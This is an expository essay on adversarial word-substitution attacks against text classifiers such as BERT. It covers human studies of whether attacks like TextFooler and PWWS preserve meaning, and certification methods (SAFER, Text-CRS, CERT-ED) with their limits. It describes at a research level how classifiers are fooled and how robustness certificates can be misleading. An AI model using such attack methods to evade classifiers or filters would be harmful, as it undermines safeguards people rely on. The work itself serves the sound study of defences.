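The risk is greater when labels depend on finer distinctions. Jia and colleagues also certified classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the attacker allowed to change only the second sentence. "A man is walking" follows from "A man is strolling through a park", but "A man is marching" does not, so replacing *walking* with *marching* changes the correct answer even though the words are fairly close in meaning. Their certified accuracy on this task was 72.7 per cent, almost as high as on film reviews.

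Jia and colleagues conclude that this type of robustness is necessary, though not sufficient, for a model to truly understand language. But it is necessary only if the original label is correct for every version in the set. If a stack of replacements turns praise into criticism, a model that understood the review would change its answer.

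## How readers judge texts with several words replaced

A certificate for a film review assumes that every version in the perturbation set deserves the review's original label. Readers can check this, but their answers depend on what they see and what the researcher asks. People who see only the words *bold* and *brash* may agree that one can usually replace the other. People who see the critic's "a bold, simple and moving film" next to "a brash, simplistic and sentimental film" will probably say that the meaning has changed. People who see only the altered sentence can say whether the critic liked the film, but not whether the meaning has changed.

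Researchers have used judgments of word pairs, whole texts and labels as evidence of whether replacing words preserves meaning. The three kinds of judgment often give different results.

### Judging one replacement

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested four programs that attack classifiers by replacing words. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, takes its replacements from the 50 words with the nearest vectors. PWWS takes them from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to suggest words that fit in the same place.

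The attacks altered news articles and Yelp reviews. For each attack, ten paid online workers judged each of 100 word pairs without seeing the text. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that replacing the first word with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Five workers judged each of another 100 replacements in a short fragment of the text. The last column of the table gives the share of these with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

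| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in a fragment | Approved in a fragment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

Since 4 was the neutral answer, workers on average rejected the replacements from all four attacks. In a first test run, many workers misunderstood the question and agreed that *bad* could replace *good*, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same.

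The rating for PWWS drops sharply when workers see the surrounding words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the likely reason, which is that PWWS collects synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that the text does not use. In "I highly recommend it", for example, *recommend* means to speak well of something, but WordNet also lists *urge* as a synonym for another sense, and "I highly urge it" is not what the reviewer meant.

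Chiang and Lee used WordNet instead of human readers to check 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in 4,140 news articles. Only 20.2 per cent were synonyms in the sense the article used, and 75.4 per cent were synonyms in some other sense. An average article had about six replacements, of which one or two kept the right sense.

Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to check the word vectors that TextFooler uses. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours, on average about one was a synonym in any sense, one or two were other forms of the same word, and 27 were neither. WordNet is a strict test, though, because two words can be close in meaning without sharing a synonym set, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people about the 27.

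### Judging the whole text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge whole reviews that TextFooler or Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search had altered. They chose 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and data set. Ten online workers saw each altered review next to the original, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

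The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic search. Morris and colleagues had proposed that an attack should count as preserving meaning only if the average is at least 4, which stood for "agree". The workers also disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a text.

TextFooler changed a director's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Another review called a film watchable "yet hardly memorable", and a single replacement turned this into "yet just memorable". *Hardly* and *just* are near-synonyms in "She had hardly arrived when the phone rang", but here the change turns a complaint into mild praise.

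The wording of the question matters as much here as it did for word pairs. Morris and colleagues point out that people who rate how *similar* two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. For example, two reviews are very similar as pieces of writing if the only difference is that one has *hardly* where the other has *just*. Hauser and colleagues make the same point about long documents, where a judge may not look for the few words that changed.

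Hauser and colleagues asked workers to rate single replacements, not whole texts. They used these ratings to calculate their paper's best-known figure, that between 96 and 99 per cent of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They counted a text as valid only if all its replacements were valid, and estimated the probability of this by multiplying the probabilities for each replacement. If 24 per cent of an attack's replacements are valid, this method estimates that 24 per cent of texts with one replacement are valid, about 6 per cent of those with two and 1.4 per cent of those with three.

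This assumes that each replacement passes or fails independently. If good replacements tended to occur in the same texts, far more texts would pass. For example, if every text had three replacements that were either all good or all bad, 24 per cent of the texts would pass instead of 1.4 per cent.

The definition also does not account for how replacements combine. The job reference with *cautious*, *blunt* and *rigid* would count as valid if workers had approved each word separately. Hauser and colleagues assume that people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable, so they consider their estimate generous. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it.

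More recent checks of whole texts have given very different results from earlier ones. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), which describes an entry in a competition to fool classifiers, human judges found that only 11 per cent of the altered texts kept their meaning, though automatic scores were much higher. About half of the examples the team then examined contained new false information. In one, a professional athlete had become a professional maid. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges said that 7 per cent of the altered fact-checking texts kept their meaning, 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent made no sense. That attack could delete words as well as replace them.

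*PromptRobust* (2023) reports much better results for altered instructions to language models. Five volunteers judged a sample of 100 and found at least 85 per cent acceptable for each kind of attack. An instruction can be reworded a good deal and remain acceptable because its reader needs to know only what to do. *Perturber*, a 2026 program for altering texts, had a success rate of 74 per cent for word-level edits, but a language model judged those edits. In the tests with documents, model judges tended to overrate damaged texts that still looked like the originals.

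### Judging only the label

Early attack papers mostly defended their methods by reporting that readers still gave the altered texts their original labels, as Alzantot and colleagues' volunteers usually did. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves both a text's meaning and the class people assign to it.

For many purposes, it is enough that an edited text keeps its label. An advertisement that a sender rewords to get past a spam filter is still spam, even if it now describes the product a little differently. In one of Chiang and Lee's examples, TextFooler changed a news article about arthritis patients in Singapore into one about bursitis patients in Malaysia. The article now reports something false, but a program that sorts news by topic should still put it in the same category.

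The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of films and services, none longer than 50 words. Participants first read five altered reviews and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and labelled each positive or negative. They then saw four other altered reviews next to their originals and said whether each kept the meaning, answering "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4).

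| Attack | Correct label (%) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 2.11 |
| No attack | 88.8 | |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people put 28 per cent of the altered reviews in the wrong class, but people also misclassified 11 per cent of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28. Guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so the results for BAE and CLARE are close to chance.

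The first four attacks in the table support the defence, because the share of correct labels for each was not significantly different from the share for unaltered reviews. FGA is especially relevant because it is the repaired genetic search that Jia and colleagues used to test their certificates. As they expected, readers mostly gave its reviews the right label. FGA also had the highest rating for meaning, but at 2.67 this was still below "almost".

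Readers labelled the reviews altered by Kuleshov's attack almost as well as unaltered ones, but on average they said the meaning survived only "somehow". A review, like the fan's note about Jim Carrey, can lose many of its details and still be positive.

Replacing words can also change a text's correct label with little or no change in meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing *why* with *wherefore* keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its correct label. A tiny change in meaning could also change the label of a lukewarm film review, which is close to the boundary between positive and negative.

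Whether the label is enough depends on the task. In fact-checking, the label may depend on a single detail, such as whether somebody was an athlete or a maid. *FLUKE* (2025), a framework for testing language models on altered texts, has people relabel the texts so that researchers can tell a model's mistake from a change in the correct answer.

### Stricter thresholds

Programs that replace words usually require a minimum similarity between the old and new words, between the old and new texts, or both. Morris and colleagues used people's ratings of word pairs to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words; TextFooler had required only 0.5. They then tried five limits for whole passages, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts at each limit. On average, raters agreed that the texts kept their meaning at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker and ran the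 attack again.

| Reviews | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

The limit for words made the most difference. With the other new rules in place, the attack succeeded on 87.1 per cent of IMDB reviews without this limit, and on 45.0 per cent without the limit for passages.

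The stricter attack also replaced fewer words. In the single-sentence reviews it replaced 11.1 per cent of them instead of 18.9, or about two words instead of four in a 20-word sentence. The ratings may have risen partly because there were fewer replacements, not only because each was closer in meaning. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

Hauser and colleagues found that some of TextFooler's success came from a chain of edits. In the version they ran, the program compared each altered text with the previous one instead of the original. When they kept the same limits but compared with the original, the success rate fell from 85 to 25 per cent on news articles and from 90 to 49 per cent on Yelp reviews. After they raised the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for texts, the rates fell to 8 and 11 per cent.

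Chiang and Lee instead list TextFooler among the attacks that compare with the original text. The two papers may be describing different versions of the program. The version Hauser and colleagues ran seems to have compared with the previous text, because otherwise the correction should not have caused such a large drop.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. Low attack success rates don't quite prove this, because strict similarity limits also remove some good replacements. Workers approved some replacements whose similarity was well below the limits that Morris and colleagues chose. People can also find replacements that programs struggle to find. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that volunteers who could see the classifier's prediction after each change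 produced many texts that it misclassified, using replacements that preserved the meaning.

A stricter limit can also keep the wrong replacements. Chiang and Lee found that, by this measure, different forms of the same word tend to be more similar than true synonyms. The attack with Morris and colleagues' limits changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed", which readers would understand but take for a typing error. The grammar checker often misses such errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it found only 0.97 errors. So the higher ratings for meaning do not show that the program had become good at finding synonyms.

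### Texts with more words replaced

The attacks differ in how many words they change, so we cannot tell from their results alone how much harm each extra replacement does. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested for an effect directly. They grouped the altered reviews by the share of words replaced, up to 5 per cent, up to 10 per cent and so on to 40 per cent. Reviews with more replacements had less clear meanings and kept less of the original, but the researchers found no correlation between the share of replaced words and how often readers gave the correct label.

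The fall in meaning is what we would expect if small changes add up, but part of it may come from differences between the attacks. FGA and IGA, which had the highest ratings for meaning, never changed more than 20 per cent of the words, so the groups above 20 per cent contain only reviews from the other seven attacks, whose replacements were worse to begin with.

The result for labels is harder to interpret, because the attacks stop as soon as they fool the classifier. The reviews with the most replacements are therefore those whose original label was hardest to change, perhaps because they contain many words of strong praise or complaint. Readers may also find these reviews easy to label, which could hide any harm from the extra replacements.

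*Double Perturbation* (2021) gives better evidence that one replacement can affect the next. For 100 successful attacks, annotators judged the sentiment of a text before and after a synonym replacement, starting once from the original text and once from a version the researchers had already altered. The sentiment stayed the same for 85 per cent of the originals but only 71 per cent of the altered versions. The researchers call this a measure of meaning, although it covers only sentiment labels. The altered versions also came from attacks that had fooled a classifier, so they may have been unusually ambiguous for people too.

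None of these studies adds approved replacements to a single text one at a time and asks readers about each result. An experiment could do this as follows.

1. Choose some film reviews and find eight replacements for each, all in different places. Keep a replacement only if most judges accept the review with that change alone.
2. For each review, make versions with one, two, four and eight of these replacements. Choose which ones at random, without using a classifier.
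3. Show some readers each version next to the original and ask whether the meaning is the same. Ask other readers, who see only the altered version, whether the review is positive and how positive it is. Nobody should see two versions of the same review.
4. Include unaltered reviews in both groups, since readers mislabel some of those as well.

If losses of meaning simply add up, the rating for a version with four replacements should fall by about the sum of the drops for the four single replacements. A larger fall would mean that the replacements reinforce one another, as in the job reference, and a smaller fall would mean that some cancel out, like the coin tosses in the coffee example.

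Random choice would tend to mix harsher and kinder words, so the experiment also needs versions in which the replacements are all harsher or all kinder. The set that Jia and colleagues certify includes both mixed and one-sided versions, some with many more replacements than the texts people have judged. Dyrmishi and colleagues' reviews had at most 50 words, so FGA could change no more than ten words in each, whereas half of the certified reviews have at least 33 words that an attacker may replace.

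## Certificates that limit the number of changes

Jia and colleagues' certificates cover texts in which an attacker has replaced every word that has a substitute. Other certificates set a perturbation budget, which limits how many changes an attacker can stack but doesn't improve any single replacement.

Suppose a text has 20 words and each has four substitutes. An attacker can replace exactly k words in C(20, k) × 4ᵏ ways, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 words. A budget of R covers all the texts with at most R replacements.

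| Budget R | Texts covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 3,121 |
| 3 | 76,081 |
| 10 | about 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 (no limit) | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

A certificate limited to three replacements covers less than a billionth of the texts that an unlimited one covers, and the texts it covers are closer to the original. With no limit, the average text has 16 of its 20 words replaced, because only one of the five options for each word is the original. But even with a limit of three, a judge who approves each replacement separately has read only 81 of the 76,081 texts, and 96 per cent of the covered texts contain three replacements.

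### Voting on random copies

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) define the set of texts an attacker can produce by replacing at most R words with synonyms. They expect all these texts to "have the same semantic meaning" as the original for human readers, but report no test of this with readers. In their experiments they set R to the length of the text, so the attacker could replace every word.

SAFER works with any classifier because it uses only the labels the classifier gives, whereas computing interval bounds requires tracking the arithmetic inside the network.

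1. Give each word a sampling set of up to 100 words, including the word itself.
2. Make 5,000 copies of the text. In each copy, replace every word with one drawn at random from its sampling set.
3. Have the classifier label each copy, and choose the label with the most votes.

If an attacker replaces *clever* with *cunning*, the program draws from the sampling set of *cunning* instead. Suppose each set has 100 words and they share 95. Then 95 per cent of the draws come from the shared words, which are equally likely under both sets, so the attacker can shift at most 5 per cent of the votes. If the attacker replaces several words, they can influence every copy except those in which all the draws for the replaced words come from shared words. The program draws each word independently, so the fraction of copies the attacker can't influence is the product of the overlaps.

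The table applies this to a review that gets 90 per cent positive votes and 10 per cent negative, with an overlap of 95 per cent for every word.

| Words replaced | Copies with only shared words (%) | Lowest positive share (%) | Highest negative share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 75.7 | 24.3 |
| 9 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

The certificate covers nine replacements in the review but not ten. Even with a unanimous vote, it would cover only 13, because 0.95¹⁴ is less than a half. When the overlaps differ, the calculation uses the R smallest, which is the best case for the attacker. The 5,000 votes are only a sample, so Ye and colleagues require an extra margin, about 4.6 percentage points with two labels, to keep the chance of a wrong certificate to 1 per cent.

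With BERT as the classifier, SAFER certified 87.35 per cent of film reviews with no limit on the number of replacements. With a small convolutional network it certified 81.16 per cent, against 79.74 for Jia and colleagues' interval bounds. On Amazon product reviews, which have five labels instead of two, SAFER certified only 24.92 per cent and the interval bounds 14.00.

For the film reviews with certificates, the product of the overlaps must be above a half. A review with 33 replaceable words therefore needs an average overlap of about 98 per cent. SAFER can reach such high overlaps because of how it builds the sampling sets.

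### Sampling along chains of synonyms

Ye and colleagues count two words as synonyms if their adjusted word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This is a tolerance relation, and the attacker may use only direct synonyms. The sampling sets are wider. Each contains the 100 words most similar to the original word among all those connected to it by a chain of synonyms, which is the transitive closure again. If the chains reach fewer than 100 words, the set contains all of them.

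Suppose *damp*, *moist*, *wet* and *soaked* form such a group, with synonyms only between neighbours. All four words then have the same sampling set, so the overlap is 100 per cent. The votes for "The towel is damp" and "The towel is soaked" come from the same random copies, so the two sentences always get the same label. Jones and colleagues got the same result by giving one code to each connected group. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same when direct synonyms replace each other, but the classifier also ignores the difference between the two ends of a chain.

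In a large group, drift is limited because the program ranks words by their similarity to the original word, not to the previous word in the chain. The chains determine only which words are eligible.

Larger sampling sets overlap more, but they also put less suitable words into the copies given to the classifier. With 20 words in each set, the small network classified 88.5 per cent of film reviews correctly but could certify only 65.6 per cent. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1 and 81.2 per cent. With 1,000, they were 67.5 and 65.1 per cent, so nearly every correct answer had a certificate, but far fewer answers were correct.

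### Weighting substitutes by similarity

SAFER draws every word in a sampling set with the same probability. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) consider this unrealistic, because *excellent* is a closer substitute for *good* than *admirable* is. *Text-CRS*, their paper, ranks each word's substitutes by similarity and makes the closer ones more likely. In its example with five ranks, *excellent* has rank 1 and *admirable* has rank 4, so *excellent* is about 20 times as likely to be drawn.

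Text-CRS also measures the budget by adding up the ranks of the substitutes rather than counting replaced words. With a budget of 5, an attacker could replace five words with their closest substitutes, or one with its closest and another with its fourth closest. Zhang and colleagues explain that with a budget of 200, an attacker could replace every word of a 50-word sentence with its fourth-closest substitute.

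This is better than a plain count, since a close substitute uses up less of the budget than a distant one. But the attacker could also use the whole budget of 200 on just two words, replacing each with its 100th-closest neighbour. Chiang and Lee found that only about one of a word's 30 nearest neighbours was a synonym in any sense, so the 100th probably has little to do with the original. Ranks also don't measure distance, because the closest substitute always has rank 1, whether it is almost identical in meaning or just the best of a poor list.

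On film reviews with BERT, Text-CRS certified 89.6 per cent at its best setting, against 86.4 for SAFER. Text-CRS also has certificates for texts in which an attacker has reordered, inserted or deleted words. These limit the total distance words move, so they are hard to translate into a number of edits. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 50-word text, the other 49 words each move one place and the empty slot moves 49 places to the end, for a total of 98. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest total Text-CRS can certify for such a text is 50. It concludes that for any text of more than two words, these certificates do not guarantee robustness against even one arbitrary insertion or deletion.

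### Deleting nine words in ten

CERT-ED counts changes by edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The method comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which smooths classifiers by randomly deleting parts of their input. Huang and colleagues say the original work was on detecting malware, and they extended it to classifying texts with more than two possible labels.

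A program makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word with a probability of, say, 90 per cent, classifies each remaining fragment, and takes a vote. An edit can affect a vote only if the edited word survives the deletion. If an attacker replaces r words, all r are deleted in a fraction 0.9ʳ of the copies, and those fragments match fragments of the original. The attacker can therefore change at most a fraction 1 − 0.9ʳ of the votes. The same limit holds for any mixture of r edits.

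Suppose a text gets 95 per cent of its votes for one label and 5 per cent for the other. The gap is 90 points, so an attacker has to shift 45 points from the first label to the second to close it. Five edits can shift at most 41 points and six at most 47, so the certificate covers five edits.

The table gives the median number of certified edits for the deletion rates that Huang and colleagues chose for each collection.

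| Task | Average words | Words deleted (%) | Accuracy without deletion (%) | Accuracy with deletion (%) | Median edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of news articles | 38 | 80 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 90 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Emails, spam or not | 228 | 90 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| News, reliable or not (LUN) | 270 | 90 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| News, reliable or not (SatNews) | 385 | 95 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

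At a deletion rate of 90 per cent, even a unanimous vote certifies only six edits, and the median email reaches that limit. Film reviews are as long as the emails and lose the same share of their words, but the median review has a certificate for only two edits. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective or on whether it contains the word *not*, while signs of fake news are usually spread through the whole text. If so, a random tenth of a review is more likely to leave out the words needed to classify it.

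Deleting more words allows certificates to cover more edits but lowers accuracy. At a deletion rate of 99 per cent, the median email has a certificate for 25 edits, but accuracy falls to 84.2 per cent. On film reviews, the same rate gives a median of six edits and an accuracy of 68.0 per cent.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. To keep about 23 words, for example, it deletes 90 per cent of a 230-word review and 95 per cent of a 460-word one. Varying the rate increased the average number of certified edits by more than half and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

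The same paper reports that the median number of covered texts grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to four or five more edits. Each edit can use any of about 50,000 words at any place in the text, so in the spam results from *CERT-ED*, going from six to ten edits multiplied the number of covered texts by about 10²⁸. The median certificate for a film review allows two edits, and it already covers more texts than can be made by changing any number of 20 words with four substitutes each. However, most of the texts this certificate covers contain a random word where it makes no sense.

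### Ten harmless swaps and one "not"

A limit of two or six edits is small compared with the unlimited sets, but a few edits can still change the meaning a lot, as in this 20-word review.

- The film starts slowly. I would recommend it to anyone who enjoys frightening stories about big houses and odd children.

Ten replacements give a version that most readers would accept as a paraphrase.

- The movie begins slowly. I would recommend it to anybody who likes scary tales about large homes and strange kids.

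One insertion gives the opposite advice.

- The film starts slowly. I would not recommend it to anyone who enjoys frightening stories about big houses and odd children.

A budget of two edits includes the reversed review but excludes the paraphrase. Substitution sets like SAFER's prevent this reversal because the attacker cannot insert words, but they do not prevent all such reversals. In Morris and colleagues' example, replacing *hardly* with its near-synonym *just* reverses the meaning in a single edit.

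A synonym list limits the size of each change, but not the number of changes unless it comes with a budget, while a plain edit count limits only the number. SAFER's definition limits both, though its experiments used only the lists.

### Multiplying 0.95 by itself

If the lists are good but not perfect, a larger budget makes a change in meaning more likely. Suppose that each replacement preserves the meaning with probability 0.95, that the replacements succeed or fail independently, and that a text keeps its meaning exactly when all its replacements do. Three replacements then preserve the meaning with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The probability is about 0.60 for ten replacements and about 0.46 for 15. Half of Jia and colleagues' reviews have at least 33 replaceable words, and for 33 replacements the probability is about 0.18. For ten replacements together to preserve the meaning with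 probability 0.95, each would need a probability of about 0.995.

These are probabilities for one random text, while a certificate covers every text in the set. Suppose the 20-word text has 80 possible replacements, and four of them (5 per cent), each for a different word, change the meaning. With a budget of three changes, 10,818 of the 76,081 covered texts, or about 14 per cent, contain at least one of the four. With no limit, 59 per cent do. The budget makes such texts rarer, but an attacker looking for texts that fool the classifier isn't choosing at random.

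Hauser and colleagues also assumed independence, but the assumption is probably wrong, since some sentences are easier to reword than others. If all ten replacements fail in the same 5 per cent of texts, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95, and if no two failures occur in the same text, it is 0.5. So without independence, we can conclude from the 0.95 for each replacement only that the probability for all ten is between 0.5 and 0.95.

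Even this range is based on the assumption that a set of replacements preserves a text's meaning exactly when each replacement would do so alone. The job reference is a counterexample, and so are replacements that work only together. In "the last half hour", replacing *half* with *thirty* gives "the last thirty hour", and replacing *hour* with *minutes* gives "the last half minutes". Neither replacement works alone, but together they give "the last thirty minutes".

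SAFER's own multiplication doesn't have this problem, because the program draws each word independently and the calculation is about which words it draws. There is no such guarantee that a reader's reactions to *cautious* and *blunt* are independent.

### Certified to ignore a real change

Most research on attacks concerns classifiers that are too sensitive and change their answer when the text has hardly changed. A classifier can also be too insensitive and keep its answer when the right answer has changed, which is often called excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues discussed the trade-off between these two errors for image classifiers in 2020.

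The conflict is unavoidable when two texts with different correct labels are close together. If they are one edit apart, a classifier with a one-edit certificate for either text must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

Suppose 90 per cent of CERT-ED's votes on the review that recommends the film are positive. If somebody then inserts *not*, CERT-ED deletes the new word from 90 per cent of the copies, leaving fragments of the original review. At least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the votes are therefore still positive. The majority stays positive however well the underlying classifier handles negation, because nine copies in ten don't contain *not*, and only one in a hundred contains both *not* and *recommend*.

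The reordering certificates in *Text-CRS* have a similar effect. At the highest setting, the program shuffles all the words of a text before each vote. BERT still had a certified accuracy of 91.8 per cent on film reviews, about the same as its ordinary accuracy without shuffling. Most reviews evidently contain enough telling words that their order doesn't matter. But the following two reviews contain exactly the same words.

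- This film is not bad. It is great.
- This film is bad. It is not great.

A vote over copies with their words completely shuffled must give the same result for "Arsenal beat Chelsea" and "Chelsea beat Arsenal", because the two sentences contain the same words. This matters less for a program that sorts news by topic, since both are about football, but a program that records who won could not tell them apart.

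As with the critic's bold, simple and moving film, certified accuracy would count these errors as successes.

### Adding up the changes

One remedy is to limit the total size of the changes instead of their number, so that larger changes count for more. Text-CRS does this with ranks. Adding up differences in meaning would be better if they could be measured, but there is more than one way to add them. The table compares ten small changes with one large one.

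| Method | Ten changes of 0.1 | One change of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 10 | 1 |
| Sum of the changes | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.32 | 1 |
| Largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

Jia and colleagues' sets correspond to the last row, because they limit the change to each word but not the total. Text-CRS uses a sum for synonyms and the square root of a sum of squares for insertions. The sum is appropriate if the changes all push the meaning in the same direction, and the square root if they go in unrelated directions, like the coin tosses with sugar. Since an attacker can choose the direction, a cautious designer would use the sum. But the sum also relies on the differences adding up as they did in the repair of Leitgeb's theorem, so it fails if one replacement magnifies another.

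### Reading the whole text

Another remedy is to compare each altered text as a whole with the original and remove from the set any text that changes the meaning. This would catch the job reference, which no calculation based on separate words can catch. But reading 76,081 versions of a 20-word text at ten seconds each would take one person more than 200 hours.

If only a few replacements are allowed, a program could judge every version of a text. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has about 2.8 million versions with at most three replacements. A computer can run a classifier on all of them, so it could check the label on only those that a judging program accepts as having the same meaning. This would not require an overlap calculation. Without a limit on replacements, there are too many versions to check. SAFER and interval bounds avoid checking each one, but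 only because their sets of allowed texts treat each word separately, and a judge's verdicts on whole texts don't have that structure.

The judging program also has to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to judge whether altered texts that had fooled a classifier were still similar in meaning to the originals. On average, it accepted 73 per cent of them. It accepted 85 per cent of the film reviews altered by TextFooler, although Morris and colleagues' human raters had, on average, stopped short of agreeing that such reviews kept their meaning. Zhang and colleagues take their result as evidence of how dangerous the attacks are, and note that small changes are harder to detect in longer texts. The result may equally show that the judge was too lenient, particularly as it also accepted about three-quarters of the texts from an attack that only deletes words.

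People could instead read a random sample. If 300 sampled versions of a review all deserve the original label, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the versions don't. But that could still leave up to 760 of the 76,081 versions that don't deserve the label, and an attacker has to find only one of them.

### A budget for each task

The right edit budget depends on what the classifier is for. Six edits to a long spam email will rarely make it legitimate, but one edit can reverse the verdict of a film review. Designers could set the budget by making more and more replacements in sample texts and stopping when readers start to label them differently.

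Reader studies suggest that a budget meant to preserve labels could allow more changes than one meant to preserve meaning, since reviews altered by FGA usually kept their labels but lost some of their meaning. These results are averages over the texts that one attack produced, so a budget based on them would still allow worse texts.

The number of changes a certificate allows also depends on the kind of edit. CERT-ED has separate formulas for attackers who may only insert words, only delete them, or only replace them. With 95 per cent of the votes for one label at a deletion rate of 90 per cent, the label is certain to survive if somebody removes up to 21 words, adds up to six, or makes any five edits. For film reviews, a designer might prefer to protect particular words, so that an attacker could not add or remove *not*, *never* or *hardly*. Spammers want their emails to pass as legitimate,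 but have no reason to make legitimate emails look like spam. *RS-Del* has an adjustable threshold that can increase robustness for one label at the expense of the other.

### Claiming less

The simplest remedy is to claim only what the proof establishes. For SAFER, that means no longer expecting all the covered texts to mean the same thing. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning, so it measures changes to the words rather than their meaning.

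A certificate could read, "This classifier gives the same label to every text within six edits of this one." This is useful for a spam filter even if some of those texts mean something different, because a spammer who changes six words still won't get through. For a film review, it would also mean that inserting *not* leaves the label unchanged, which a buyer may reasonably regard as a fault.
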